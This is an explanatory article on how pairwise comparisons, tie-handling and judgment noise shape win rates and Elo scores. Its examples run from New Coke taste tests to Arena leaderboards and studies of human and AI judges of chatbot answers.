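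Other explanations have nothing to do with sweetness. Participants in the taste tests judged an unmarked drink and generally weren't told that the old recipe would disappear, but customers were losing a familiar brand's original recipe. In *The Real Lesson of New Coke* (1992), Robert Schindler emphasised social influence. Individual answers had looked favourable, but in group discussions a few people who strongly disliked the change could turn others against it, much as happened across the country after the launch.

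Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin raise a broader problem with taste tests. What people see affects what they taste without their noticing, so they can't tell a researcher how much of their enjoyment comes from the drink and how much from the can. Hiding the brand removes that influence from the test, but customers still see the brand when they drink at home. Gay Mullins, who led a protest group demanding the old Coke, reportedly failed to identify it or preferred the new one in informal blind tests. That seems to favour the brand explanation, but those were short tastings too, so defenders of the sip theory could say that he might have judged differently after drinking a whole can.

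Memory may have played a more direct part. *What's New?* (2012), a report from the European Sensory Network, describes memory for tastes and smells as tuned to detecting novelty, unlike memory for faces, where people find it easier to recognise the same person than to reject a similar one. A regular Coke drinker might therefore notice that the taste had changed without being able to say how, or whether it was worse in itself. This is speculation about New Coke, but a test in which people say which of two unmarked drinks they prefer doesn't show whether either matches the one they remember.

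### When memory changes the size of the gap

Besides adding noise, memory can push judgments consistently in one direction. In the experiment with electrical pulses, when people made mistakes, they tended to overestimate the second pulse, and they did especially badly when both pulses were strong and equal. The bias disappeared when participants rated pulses without having to remember one for comparison. If the same happens with products, a present option may seem more intense than a remembered one of the same strength. This could make a rich chocolate seem better or a loud vacuum cleaner seem worse.

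Over longer periods, people lose details as well as intensity. In *Choices from Sets Including Remembered Brands*, Lynch, Marmorstein and Weigold (1988) studied how people choose between brands when they can see information about some but have to recall it for others. They argue that a feature people have to recall influences the choice only if it comes to mind and seems useful enough for deciding. Otherwise people may rely on the overall opinion they formed earlier.

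A remembered option can therefore have a much shorter description than the one in view. Suppose a man remembers his last television as "good, but with poor sound". He can compare its sound with that of a new set, but he remembers nothing specific about its menus or reflections to compare with the new set's. If he has forgotten that the old menus were maddening, he gives the new set no credit for better ones and sees a smaller gap between the two. Forgetting the old set's strengths would widen that gap. Forgetting can thus change the gap in either direction, unlike the noise in the earlier table, which affects every comparison in the same way.

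People can also use a past experience as a standard without deliberately comparing anything. In *New Yorkers Commute More Everywhere*, Simonsohn (2006) studied American households that moved between cities. Those from cities with longer average commutes chose longer commutes in the new city. A 40-minute commute may seem short to someone who is used to an hour and long to someone who is used to 20 minutes.

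Many of these households later moved again within the new city, and those from cities with long commutes then tended to choose shorter ones. People who don't mind commuting may be more likely to live in cities with long commutes, but a stable preference would not explain why their choices changed. Contrast would explain it if people gradually stop comparing the local commute with the one they left behind. Someone who replaces an old product with a better one may likewise be most impressed in the first few weeks, and the same could be true of someone who compares a new AI model with an earlier one they remember.

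Contrast effects can also disappear much faster. *A Tough Act to Follow* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2018) examines how share prices respond when companies announce their profits. It measures each surprise by comparing the announced profit with analysts' forecasts. Investors responded less favourably to a company's news if large companies had announced good surprises the day before, and more favourably if those companies had disappointed. The price movements later reversed, which suggests that investors had made a mistake rather than learned something useful from the earlier announcements.

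Surprises from two or three days earlier had no such effect. The commuters, by contrast, apparently carried their old standard into the choice of a home. Years of daily commuting probably leave a firmer standard than one morning's financial news, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show this. The commuters' behavior does mean that leaving a day between two products can't guarantee independent judgments, particularly if people used the earlier one every day for years.

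## How large a difference does a win rate show?

Side-by-side tastings were often more sensitive, possibly because judgments were less noisy. Less noise can also raise a win rate sharply while the quality gap stays the same.

### Thurstone's model

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out how win rates relate to gaps in 1927. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he assumed that a thing doesn't make quite the same impression every time. Its impressions scatter around a typical value in a bell curve, and the width of that curve (its standard deviation) measures the judgment noise. In a comparison, the judge forms one impression of each option and picks the better one. Thurstone's law is

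S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the options' typical values, so S₁ − S₂ is the quality gap. The noise in each impression is σ₁ or σ₂, and r is the correlation between the two errors in the same comparison. The remaining term, x₁₂, is the win rate converted into standard deviations on a bell curve. Rearranging the law gives

win rate = Φ( (S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The win rate thus depends on the gap divided by the noise of the comparison. As Thurstone notes in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, the law doesn't involve the physical size of the things compared, so testers can use it for essays as well as for weights.

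Suppose one chatbot's answers deserve 7.3 out of 10 on average and another's deserve 7.0, and each rating has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If we rate each chatbot once, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.12 points. The gap of 0.3 points is 0.14 standard deviations, so the better chatbot gets the higher rating Φ(0.14) ≈ 56% of the time.

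Much of this noise may have nothing to do with the chatbots. Some raters are strict, and some questions are hard to answer well. When one person judges both answers to the same question, strictness and difficulty push both impressions up or down together and cancel out. Suppose that leaves noise of 0.3 points per option. The noise of the comparison falls to 0.42 points, the gap is now 0.71 times the noise, and the better chatbot wins 76% of the time. (In Thurstone's full formula, this is the same as keeping the noise at 1.5 and setting r to 0.96.)

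The average impressions are still 7.3 and 7.0, so people perceive the same gap as before. The test has only become more sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting the better chatbot at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 620 comparisons at the lower win rate but only about 27 at the higher one.

The next table gives win rates for other gaps.

| Quality gap | Noise of 1.5 per option | Noise of 0.3 per option |
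|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.9% | 59.3% |
| 0.3 | 55.6% | 76.0% |
| 1.0 | 68.1% | 99.1% |
| 1.5 | 76.0% | over 99.9% |

If a company switches from separate ratings to pairs and the win rate rises from 56% to 76%, the noise in the judgments may have fallen to a fifth of its former level. Or the noise may have stayed the same while the comparison made judges see a gap five times as large. Either change would produce the same win rate. To find out which happened, the company could ask judges to score both answers while they are in view, then check whether the average gap grew or the scores only became more consistent.

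### From win rates to Elo points

Many AI leaderboards use a close relative of Thurstone's model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, ξ, and replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B)))

Elo ratings, best known from chess, use the same curve in different units:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

One unit of Bradley-Terry score equals about 174 Elo points. To turn a win rate into an Elo gap, the formula is

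R_A − R_B = 400 · log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

The two win rates in the example, 55.6% and 76.0%, correspond to gaps of about 39 and 200 Elo points, even though the difference in quality between the chatbots is the same in both cases.

| Elo gap | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Thurstone's model, which uses a bell curve, and the Bradley-Terry model, which uses a logistic curve, make nearly the same predictions unless the gap in quality is very large. If A beats B 76% of the time and B beats C 76% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A will beat C 92% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts 91%.

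When a win rate is near 100%, small changes in it produce large changes in the score. A win rate of 99% corresponds to a gap of about 800 Elo points and 99.9% to about 1,200, so a few careless votes can shift the score substantially. If one option wins every comparison, the formula gives an infinite gap. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) therefore advises testers to compare options that are fairly close in quality, and stresses the value of a starting assumption that keeps the estimated distances finite.

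### Ties

Judges sometimes can't choose between two answers. If the judges in the paired test declare a tie whenever their impressions differ by less than 0.25 points, the better chatbot wins 55% of comparisons, loses 10% and ties 36% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). Its score then depends on how the tester counts the ties.

| Rule | Win rate | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judges must choose | 76.0% | 200 |
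| A tie counts as half a win | 72.5% | 168 |
| The tester leaves ties out | 84.9% | 300 |

The top row assumes that judges who have to choose follow any slight preference they have. If they guess at random instead, the result is the same as counting each tie as half a win. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* reports that allowing ties generally leads to underestimated gaps, which is consistent with the second row.

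In public data from Arena, ties make up roughly 30–40% of votes. Rating systems usually assume that a tie shows two models are equally good, and move their scores closer together after each one. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They went through three sets of votes in chronological order and predicted each result from the ratings so far. When they stopped updating the ratings after ties, the predictions became 0.5% to 3.0% more accurate in relative terms, depending on the rating system, even though the systems still had to predict the ties.

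They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often ties occurred, except that ties were slightly rarer among the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps.

*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result. An AI judge declared ties on 86% of prompts when it compared a system with another labelled a clone, but on only 10% when the other system was labelled unhelpful. However, these figures come from 14 and 20 prompts respectively, and the judge had given exactly the same score, 0.85, to 61% of the answers in the main sample. The two findings are also compatible, because an obviously bad system will rarely tie with a good one, while ties among models on a public leaderboard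 may depend more on the question than on the gap in ratings.

The mix of questions can change a win rate even if the models stay the same. Suppose half the questions are so easy that the answers always tie, and the better model wins 76% of the rest. If ties count as half a win, its win rate is 63%, a lead of 92 Elo points. If the tester leaves ties out, its win rate is 76%, a lead of 200 points. The 63% figure is more useful to someone who asks both kinds of question, and the 76% figure to someone who asks only hard ones.

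### Mild agreement and strong disagreement

Because votes don't record how strongly people prefer an answer, a win rate can mislead when judges disagree. The next table assumes 100 judges with no noise.

| The judges' preferences | Win rate for A | Average advantage of A |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer A by 0.1 points | 100% | 0.1 |
| 60 prefer A by 3 points, 40 prefer B by 3 | 60% | 0.6 |
| 60 prefer A by 1 point, 40 prefer B by 2 | 60% | −0.2 |

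As with the two business school applicants, the highest win rate comes with a tiny advantage. In the bottom row, A wins most of the votes although B is better on average, because the minority prefers B more strongly than the majority prefers A. A win rate above 50% therefore shows that more judges prefer A than B, but A may still be worse on average.

Thurstone applied his model to groups as well as individuals. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, he used the simplest version, Case V, which assumes equal and uncorrelated noise for every option. In a group study, σ includes real differences of opinion as well as error. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps, notes that people differ from one another and that the same person may answer differently when asked again. Similarly, *Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for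 Frame Interpolation* (2019), which concerns video, treats the bell curve as a way to accommodate differing opinions.

A single bell curve can model mild differences of taste but not the bottom row of the table, because under Case V the option with the higher average always wins most of the votes. Asking the same judges again would help a tester interpret a 60% win rate. If most judges repeat their votes, the win rate reflects two groups who want different things, but if many switch sides, the preference is probably weak.

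### Luck in the models' answers

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may write a good answer on one attempt and a poor one on the next. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to win rates when two models use the same random numbers instead of separate ones.

Suppose a prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and the stronger model gives the good answer 50% of the time and the weaker one 40%. With shared randomness, we draw one number from 1 to 100 for both models, and each model succeeds if the number is no higher than its success rate, so the stronger model succeeds whenever the weaker one does.

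| Random numbers | Stronger model wins | Stronger model loses | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Shared | 10% | 0% | 90% |

In both rows, the stronger model wins 10 percentage points more often than it loses, so its win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win. If the tester leaves ties out, the win rate is 60% with independent numbers and 100% with shared ones.

With more than two models, even the ranking can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. A model's average win rate in this example is the share of all its comparisons that it wins outright.

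| Model | Good answers, first prompt | Good answers, second prompt | Average win rate, independent | Average win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 100% | 15.45% | 5.25% |
| Second | 48% | 90% | 15.68% | 2.25% |
| Third | 50% | 89% | 16.23% | 3.00% |

The first model ranks last with independent random numbers and first with shared ones. Its rank changes only because ties count as zero. If each tie counted as half a win, the first model would rank first and the second model last under both methods, because sharing random numbers doesn't change a model's wins minus its losses.

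Corvelo Benz and colleagues also tested six versions of Meta's Llama models on 500 questions from Arena's users, with GPT-4o as the judge. One was a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model. When the models generated answers with independent random numbers, the original and its copy had average win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%, too close to separate. With shared numbers, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original alone ranked first. The number of ties between the two rose by 24%. The experiment shows that sharing random numbers can change a ranking, but it doesn't show how much human votes would change, because no people judged the answers.

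Shared randomness suits a developer checking whether compression has damaged a model. It is harder to use for rival companies' models, because it assumes that both models divide text into the same set of word pieces. Independent answers are also closer to what users get, since someone who asks a question once gets whatever answer the model happens to produce.

### What a lead on Arena means

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say they chose pairwise voting for *Chatbot Arena* because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply the same grading standard. Differences in voters' standards are the shared noise from the worked example, since a strict voter is strict with both answers. Voters who can't decide can continue the conversation until one model seems better, or press "tie" or "both are bad".

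The site originally published Elo scores, which it updated after every vote. If E is the win rate that the current ratings predict and y is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss), a model's new rating is

R_new = R + K(y − E)

where K sets the size of the steps. A model that beats a much stronger opponent gains a lot, while one that beats a much weaker opponent gains little. Chiang and colleagues replaced this with a Bradley-Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. It finds the scores that best fit the votes as a whole, so a model's score doesn't depend on the order in which votes arrive.

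Arena's testing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets new and leading models appear in more battles and requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it gets a public score. Arena gives less weight to votes on pairs that it shows more often, so that its choice of pairs doesn't bias the scores.

Some votes now come from people who didn't set out to compare anything. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began an experiment in March that turned 10% of the site's single-model chats into battles, and it has counted those votes since 12 May. Arena discards skipped votes, so this group contains no ties. In the earlier example, leaving out ties widened the gap from 168 to 300 Elo points. Arena expected scores to shift only slightly, but a leaderboard that mixes votes with and without ties doesn't have one fixed relation between points and quality.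 Arena also found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. It corrects for both biases when calculating scores, as it does for some features of writing style.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. On the Elo scale, a 7-point lead means a win rate of 51.0%. In 100 battles against Argon, Carbon would win about two more than it lost, regardless of the number of ties.

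The next table compares Carbon with Argon and two other models. The last two columns show the quality gap under Thurstone's model, on the same 10-point scale, for the two noise levels from the worked example.

| Carbon compared with | Elo gap | Win rate | Quality gap if noise is 1.5 | Quality gap if noise is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | 51.0% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 52.9% | 0.15 | 0.03 |
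| Granite 4.1 8B | 222 | 78.2% | 1.65 | 0.33 |

Granite 4.1 8B is a small model that costs far less to run. Its 222-point deficit alone doesn't show whether its answers are much worse, or only slightly worse in a way that voters notice consistently.

A lead of 7 points is also hard to establish. If Carbon won exactly 51.0% of its direct battles with Argon, it would take about 9,500 battles for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split. Battles against other models provide further evidence. To show the remaining uncertainty, Arena uses confidence intervals to give each model a range of possible ranks, and treats two models as tied if their ranges overlap.

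Choosing the best of several scores can also create a small lead. Arena lets companies test multiple unreleased versions of a model. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a typical error of 5 points. The highest score will be nearly 8 points too high on average, which is more than Carbon's lead over Argon. Arena reduces this problem by labelling such a score preliminary until the released model has enough new votes.

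### Search results and exam scripts

Search engines can be used to test whether pairing can reveal small differences even when nobody is asked for a side-by-side verdict. A company can try two ranking methods on separate groups of users and compare absolute measures, such as how often people click, but these are noisy because people and their searches vary so much. It can instead interleave the results, so that the two methods take turns adding to a single list and each click counts for the method that supplied the result.

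Radlinski and colleagues (2008) and Chapelle and colleagues (2012) found that interleaving detected differences that absolute click measures missed. Users saw what looked like an ordinary page of results, so they had no reason to look for differences between two search engines. This supports the idea that pairing can make a test more sensitive just by removing noise. But users weren't evaluating the two methods entirely separately, because results from both competed for the same click. A method that wins most of the clicks may not help people much more than the other if the other's results would also have answered their questions.

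In exam marking, a paired test can produce differences that don't exist. In comparative judgment, examiners read two scripts at a time and say which is better, and a statistical model turns their decisions into scores. To save time, some systems use adaptive pairing, which matches scripts with similar scores so far. Bramley (2015) found that this inflates the scores' reliability, so they appear to separate good scripts from bad ones more dependably than they do.

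The Elo formula shows how this can happen. A script's estimated score is roughly the average score of its opponents plus an amount that depends on its own win rate. Suppose all the scripts are equally good, but one wins 60% of its comparisons by luck. That win rate adds 70 Elo points, so against randomly chosen opponents, whose scores average near the middle of the scale, the script would end up about 70 points above the middle.

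Adaptive pairing instead matches a lucky script with other lucky scripts. If its opponents' average lead over the middle is 80% of its own, the 70 points are only the remaining 20%, so its estimated lead is about 350 points. Unlucky scripts fall in the same way. The scores spread out, and examiners appear to have found large differences among identical scripts.

This danger is greatest when each script has only a few comparisons, because luck evens out over a long series. Arena also paired close rivals more often in its early data, but it already had about 8,000 votes per model. An exam board could check its results by giving randomly chosen pairs to a second group of examiners, because scripts that were only lucky the first time would not tend to win again.

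## Do judges of AI outputs reach different verdicts in pairs than one at a time?

A higher win rate can come from less noise or from a larger perceived gap, so win rates alone don't show whether pairing changes how judges see AI answers. The most direct evidence comes from studies where judges evaluate the same answers, or at least answers from the same models, both in pairs and one at a time.

### People who rated answers and people who compared them

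Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and pairwise comparisons of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. For the ratings, people scored each answer by itself from 1 to 7, considering its accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. For the comparisons, people saw two answers to the same question and picked the better one or called them equal. Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into verdicts, with the higher-scored answer winning, and checked how often these matched the direct verdicts in 500 pairs.

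| Verdicts from the two tasks | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The verdicts from the two tasks matched in only about 41% of pairs, but most of the mismatches involved a tie in one task. When both tasks produced a winner, it was the same answer about two thirds of the time.

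Some of the mismatch that Bansal and colleagues attribute to the task may be noise, because people also disagree when they do the same task. When a fourth person compared a pair that three others had already compared, the fourth verdict agreed with the majority 62.7% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called the answers equal. By the same scoring, the two tasks in the table agree 63.1% of the time, so changing the task produced about as much disagreement as changing the person. Neither figure is high, since random verdicts with similar proportions of wins and ties would score about 55%. The two tasks also conflicted more often when the answers seemed close in quality, as would be expected from noise.

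Some of the reversals may still have a systematic cause. In one example, people who compared two answers favoured the dense one because the other seemed dull, while people who rated the answers marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. But the paper's abstract says people tended to rate dense answers higher and to favour accurate ones in pairs, which is the opposite pattern. The study therefore doesn't establish which features matter more when people compare answers than when they rate them.

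Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a system's apparent improvement depends on whether people rate answers or compare them. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from Alpaca. People judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. When people compared answers directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the answer picked by the ratings-trained model 39.2%, and the one picked by the comparison-trained model 45.1%. When people rated the answers instead, the gains over a random answer were about 5 points for the ratings-trained model and 4 for the comparison-trained one.

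A developer who trains and tests with comparisons may thus see a larger gain than one who tests with ratings. The larger gain isn't necessarily an exaggeration, because the comparisons may have picked up an improvement that the ratings missed. The people in the comparison task also didn't say how much better the winner was, so the study can't show whether pairing outputs makes people see larger differences between them.

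Testing whether judges reach different verdicts in pairs requires changing what they see without changing how they respond. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) does this by comparing three settings. Annotators assess translations one at a time with MQM, a system for marking errors, assess two side by side with MQM, or see two side by side and only rank them. The first two settings differ in what annotators see, and the last two in how they respond. The paper estimates that ranking costs about a third less than ordinary MQM, so developers have a reason to use it even if it doesn't change the results.

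### Chatting with one model or two

Seeing outputs in pairs may help people notice some differences more than others. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared a chatbot called BlenderBot3B with three variants: one with no minimum answer length, one about a thirtieth of the size, and one with no training on conversations.

Paid online workers judged the models in several ways. Some chatted with a partner that offered two replies at every turn, one from each model, and chose the one they preferred. Others read two finished conversations and chose the speaker they would rather talk to. Another group chatted with one model and rated it from 1 to 5 at the end. To turn these ratings into win rates, Smith and colleagues repeatedly drew one rating at random for each of two models and counted how often BlenderBot3B's was higher.

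| What the other model lacked | Choosing replies | Choosing between conversations | Rating one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum answer length | 74% | 77% | 58% |
| Size | 49% | 56% | 60% |
| Training on conversations | 93% | 70% | 71% |

The figures are BlenderBot3B's win rates when people were asked which partner they would prefer. Pairing separated the models much better when they differed in answer length. Smith and colleagues suggest that people notice this difference more easily when they see both models. This fits the evaluability hypothesis, since few people know how long a chatbot's reply ought to be. But noise could also explain part of the result. Workers' ratings of single models varied noticeably from day to day, and having one person compare both models cancels much of that variation. On the 5-point scale, BlenderBot3B scored 4.19 and the version without a minimum length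 scored 4.02. Nobody rated the two side by side on that scale, so we can't tell whether the gap of 0.17 would have grown.

Pairing had no such advantage in the other two rows. Rating a single model separated the large and small models slightly better than either kind of comparison did. In the last row, the two pairwise tasks differed by 23 points, while choosing between conversations and rating one model gave almost the same result. A judge will probably notice a reply that makes no sense while chatting with a model, but may skim past it when reading a transcript. Whether the judge chats or reads can therefore matter more than whether they judge one model or two.

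The result also depends on how researchers count choices. In the comparison of answer lengths, people chose BlenderBot3B's reply 63% of the time. The figure rises to 74% if the opening turn is dropped and researchers count only which model won more turns in each conversation. The judgments are the same, but combining several of them averages out some of the noise. The opening turn was also a poor guide to quality. The large model did very badly against the small one there, apparently because it greeted people with "Hi" or "Hello" less often.

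### Correcting for length and layout

People don't always favour longer answers. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in average length between winning and losing answers, but Alpaca's answers could contain at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), which left little room for a difference.

Answers on Arena vary more. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed about 5,200 Arena votes. They had GPT-4-Turbo label the answers on 29 properties, such as friendliness and clarity, then estimated how much each property affected an answer's chance of winning when the others were equal. In casual conversation, length helped most. For requests for advice, rich information, length and good formatting helped most. In many kinds of conversation, voters also disliked answers that admitted the model's limits.

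Arena tries to remove such effects from its scores. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, use a similar correction, which adds a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B + w·x)))

Here x contains the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. The weights w measure how much each difference affects the votes, and the method estimates them together with the models' scores.

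Suppose model A beats model B in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 Elo points, and usually writes longer answers. If the extra length is worth 60 points, judging from votes across the site, A's corrected lead is 40 points, or a win rate of 56%. The correction can also change the ranking. If model C writes answers as short as B's and trails A by 50 points, it will be 10 points ahead of A after the correction.

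The corrected score instead estimates which model would win if both wrote in the same style. This may be unfair to a model whose longer answers contain information that people need. The correction also can't show whether pairing caused the preference for length, since people who read a single answer may like long ones too. The best evidence for that is still the comparison of answer lengths by Smith and colleagues, in which length counted for more when people saw answers from both models.

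### AI judges and superficial appeal

Many developers now use language models as judges. A model can score a single answer and then judge it in a pair without access to the first judgment, whereas people can't reliably forget what they have read. Researchers can also keep the instructions and answers the same and change only the task.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant features affect AI judges more when they compare two answers than when they score one at a time. They wrote prompts with three formatting rules each, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords, and used a program to check that the answers followed all three. They then rewrote each answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking the rules. They told the judges to consider only the formatting, so the right verdict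 was a tie.

When the judges scored the answers one at a time from 1 to 7, the original and the rewritten version tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When the same judges compared the two answers side by side, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the instructions allowed ties, and they tended to favour the rewritten answer.

In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. They took the answer that a judge had ranked lower, rewrote it in one of the three ways, and had the judge evaluate it again. The rewritten answer then ranked above the other answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only about 9% of the time when the judge scored each answer separately. The two judges with 70 billion or more parameters were no more resistant to the rewriting, on average, than the two with 3 billion.

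The formatting experiment is stronger evidence of bias because a program had confirmed that neither answer was better. On open-ended questions, a fuller or more confident answer may be better, and Tripathi and colleagues say they measured changes in the verdict, not its accuracy. A method whose verdicts seldom change may also miss real improvements.

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' verdicts with human labels on two sets of questions. LLMBar-Adversarial pairs an answer that follows the instructions with one that looks good but doesn't. The questions from MT-Bench were not designed to deceive the judge. The table shows how often each AI judge agreed with the human label.

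| AI judge | Deceptive answers, scored alone | Deceptive answers, in pairs | Ordinary answers, scored alone | Ordinary answers, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Judging answers in pairs made four judges worse on the deceptive answers and better on the ordinary ones. It made a fifth, the small Llama 3.1 8B, worse on both. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than chance on the deceptive pairs, which means it usually chose the attractive answer over the correct one. The effect was much smaller for GPT-4o.

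The advantage of pairs on ordinary answers may be partly an artefact of scoring. For the deceptive answers, Jeong and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it, which makes ties rare. For the ordinary answers, they used the single score the judge wrote down. Two answers often get the same score, and a tie counts as an error whenever people preferred one of them.

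Jeong and colleagues asked a judge to explain the strengths and weaknesses of both answers in each deceptive pair before deciding, then read 100 explanations that ended in the wrong verdict. In 64, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but chose it anyway. Comparing the answers seems to have changed how much weight the judge gave the flaw.

### Assessing each answer alone first

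Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy called PREPAIR. The judge first assesses each answer in writing without seeing the other, then sees both answers with both assessments and picks a winner. In their illustration, one answer cheerfully gives the derivative of 2x² + 5x as 2x + 5, and the other is just "4x + 5". The judge finds the first wrong and the second right in the separate assessments, before the friendlier tone can influence a comparison.

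The improvement could come from the judge writing more before deciding. To check this, Jeong and colleagues also tested a version in which the judge wrote the same kind of assessments while seeing both answers. The table shows accuracy on the deceptive answers.

| AI judge | Ordinary comparison | Assessments written with both in view | Assessments written separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36% | 38% | 54% |
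| Claude 3 Haiku | 41% | 43% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 78% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 86% | 86% |

Accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points on average when the judge wrote its assessment of each answer separately, but by only 3 points when it could see both answers. Most of the benefit therefore came from separating the answers. GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved, perhaps because seeing the answers in pairs had barely reduced it.

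The remedy made two of the four judges tested less accurate on ordinary answers. Accuracy fell from 67% to 64% for GPT-4o mini and from 68% to 65% for GPT-4, and barely changed for the other two. The extra assessments also take more computing, although a developer can reuse an assessment each time the same answer appears in a new pair.

The method resembles Hsee and Zhang's untested idea of having loudspeaker buyers write down an impression of each set in turn. The results for AI judges don't show that it would work for people, who might ignore their notes once both options are in front of them.

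### Distinctions hidden by tied scores

Reluctance to declare ties is a fault when two answers are equally good but useful when one is better. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied judges that must pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so many answers tied.

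Landesberg then had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and the direct comparisons tied in 3.9%. To test whether the extra decisions were good, Landesberg measured "recovery", the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieved. Suppose two answers are worth 0.9 and 0.7. Random choice yields 0.8 on average and perfect choice 0.9, so a judge whose choices average 0.85 has a recovery of 50%. Recovery was 21.1% with separate scores and 61.2% with direct comparisons.

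The most informative cases are the 3,662 pairs in which the scores tied but the reference scores favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared these answers directly, it picked a winner in nearly all the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. A judge that invented differences at random would have been right half the time, however large the gap between the answers, but accuracy across the comparisons rose from 66% when the answers were close to 94% when they were far apart.

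These figures depend on reference scores that Landesberg describes as proxies for true quality. The 7,000 pairs also include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raises the overall results. The advantage disappeared in a stricter test that used four answers per prompt and carefully counted the computing used. Comparing every pair of four answers takes six judgments, while scoring each answer takes four, and comparing every pair did worse than scoring for both judges tested.

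A language model that judges answers one at a time may already distinguish between them more finely than its recorded scores show. The model gives a probability to every possible score, but developers usually record only the most likely one. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, while another has a 60% chance of 7 and a 40% chance of 6. Both receive a 7, but their average scores are 7.4 and 6.6.

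In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested these averages on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of cases, and in those cases the average picked the better answer 72% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 35% and 69%. The judges had often distinguished the answers without comparing them, but using only the most likely score hid the difference.

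### Same scale, different view

Wang and colleagues also ran something close to the cleaner test that the human studies lack. Their judges scored answers from 1 to 9, either one at a time or two in the same prompt. They showed each pair in both orders to remove any preference for the answer that came first. The next table gives accuracy on two parts of RewardBench, using average scores and no written reasoning.

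| AI judge | Hard chat, scored alone | Hard chat, scored together | Reasoning, scored alone | Reasoning, scored together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 70.8% | 88.0% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.8% | 45.0% | 81.9% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.1% | 39.3% | 77.5% | 80.2% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 54.4% | 43.0% | 77.6% | 75.1% |

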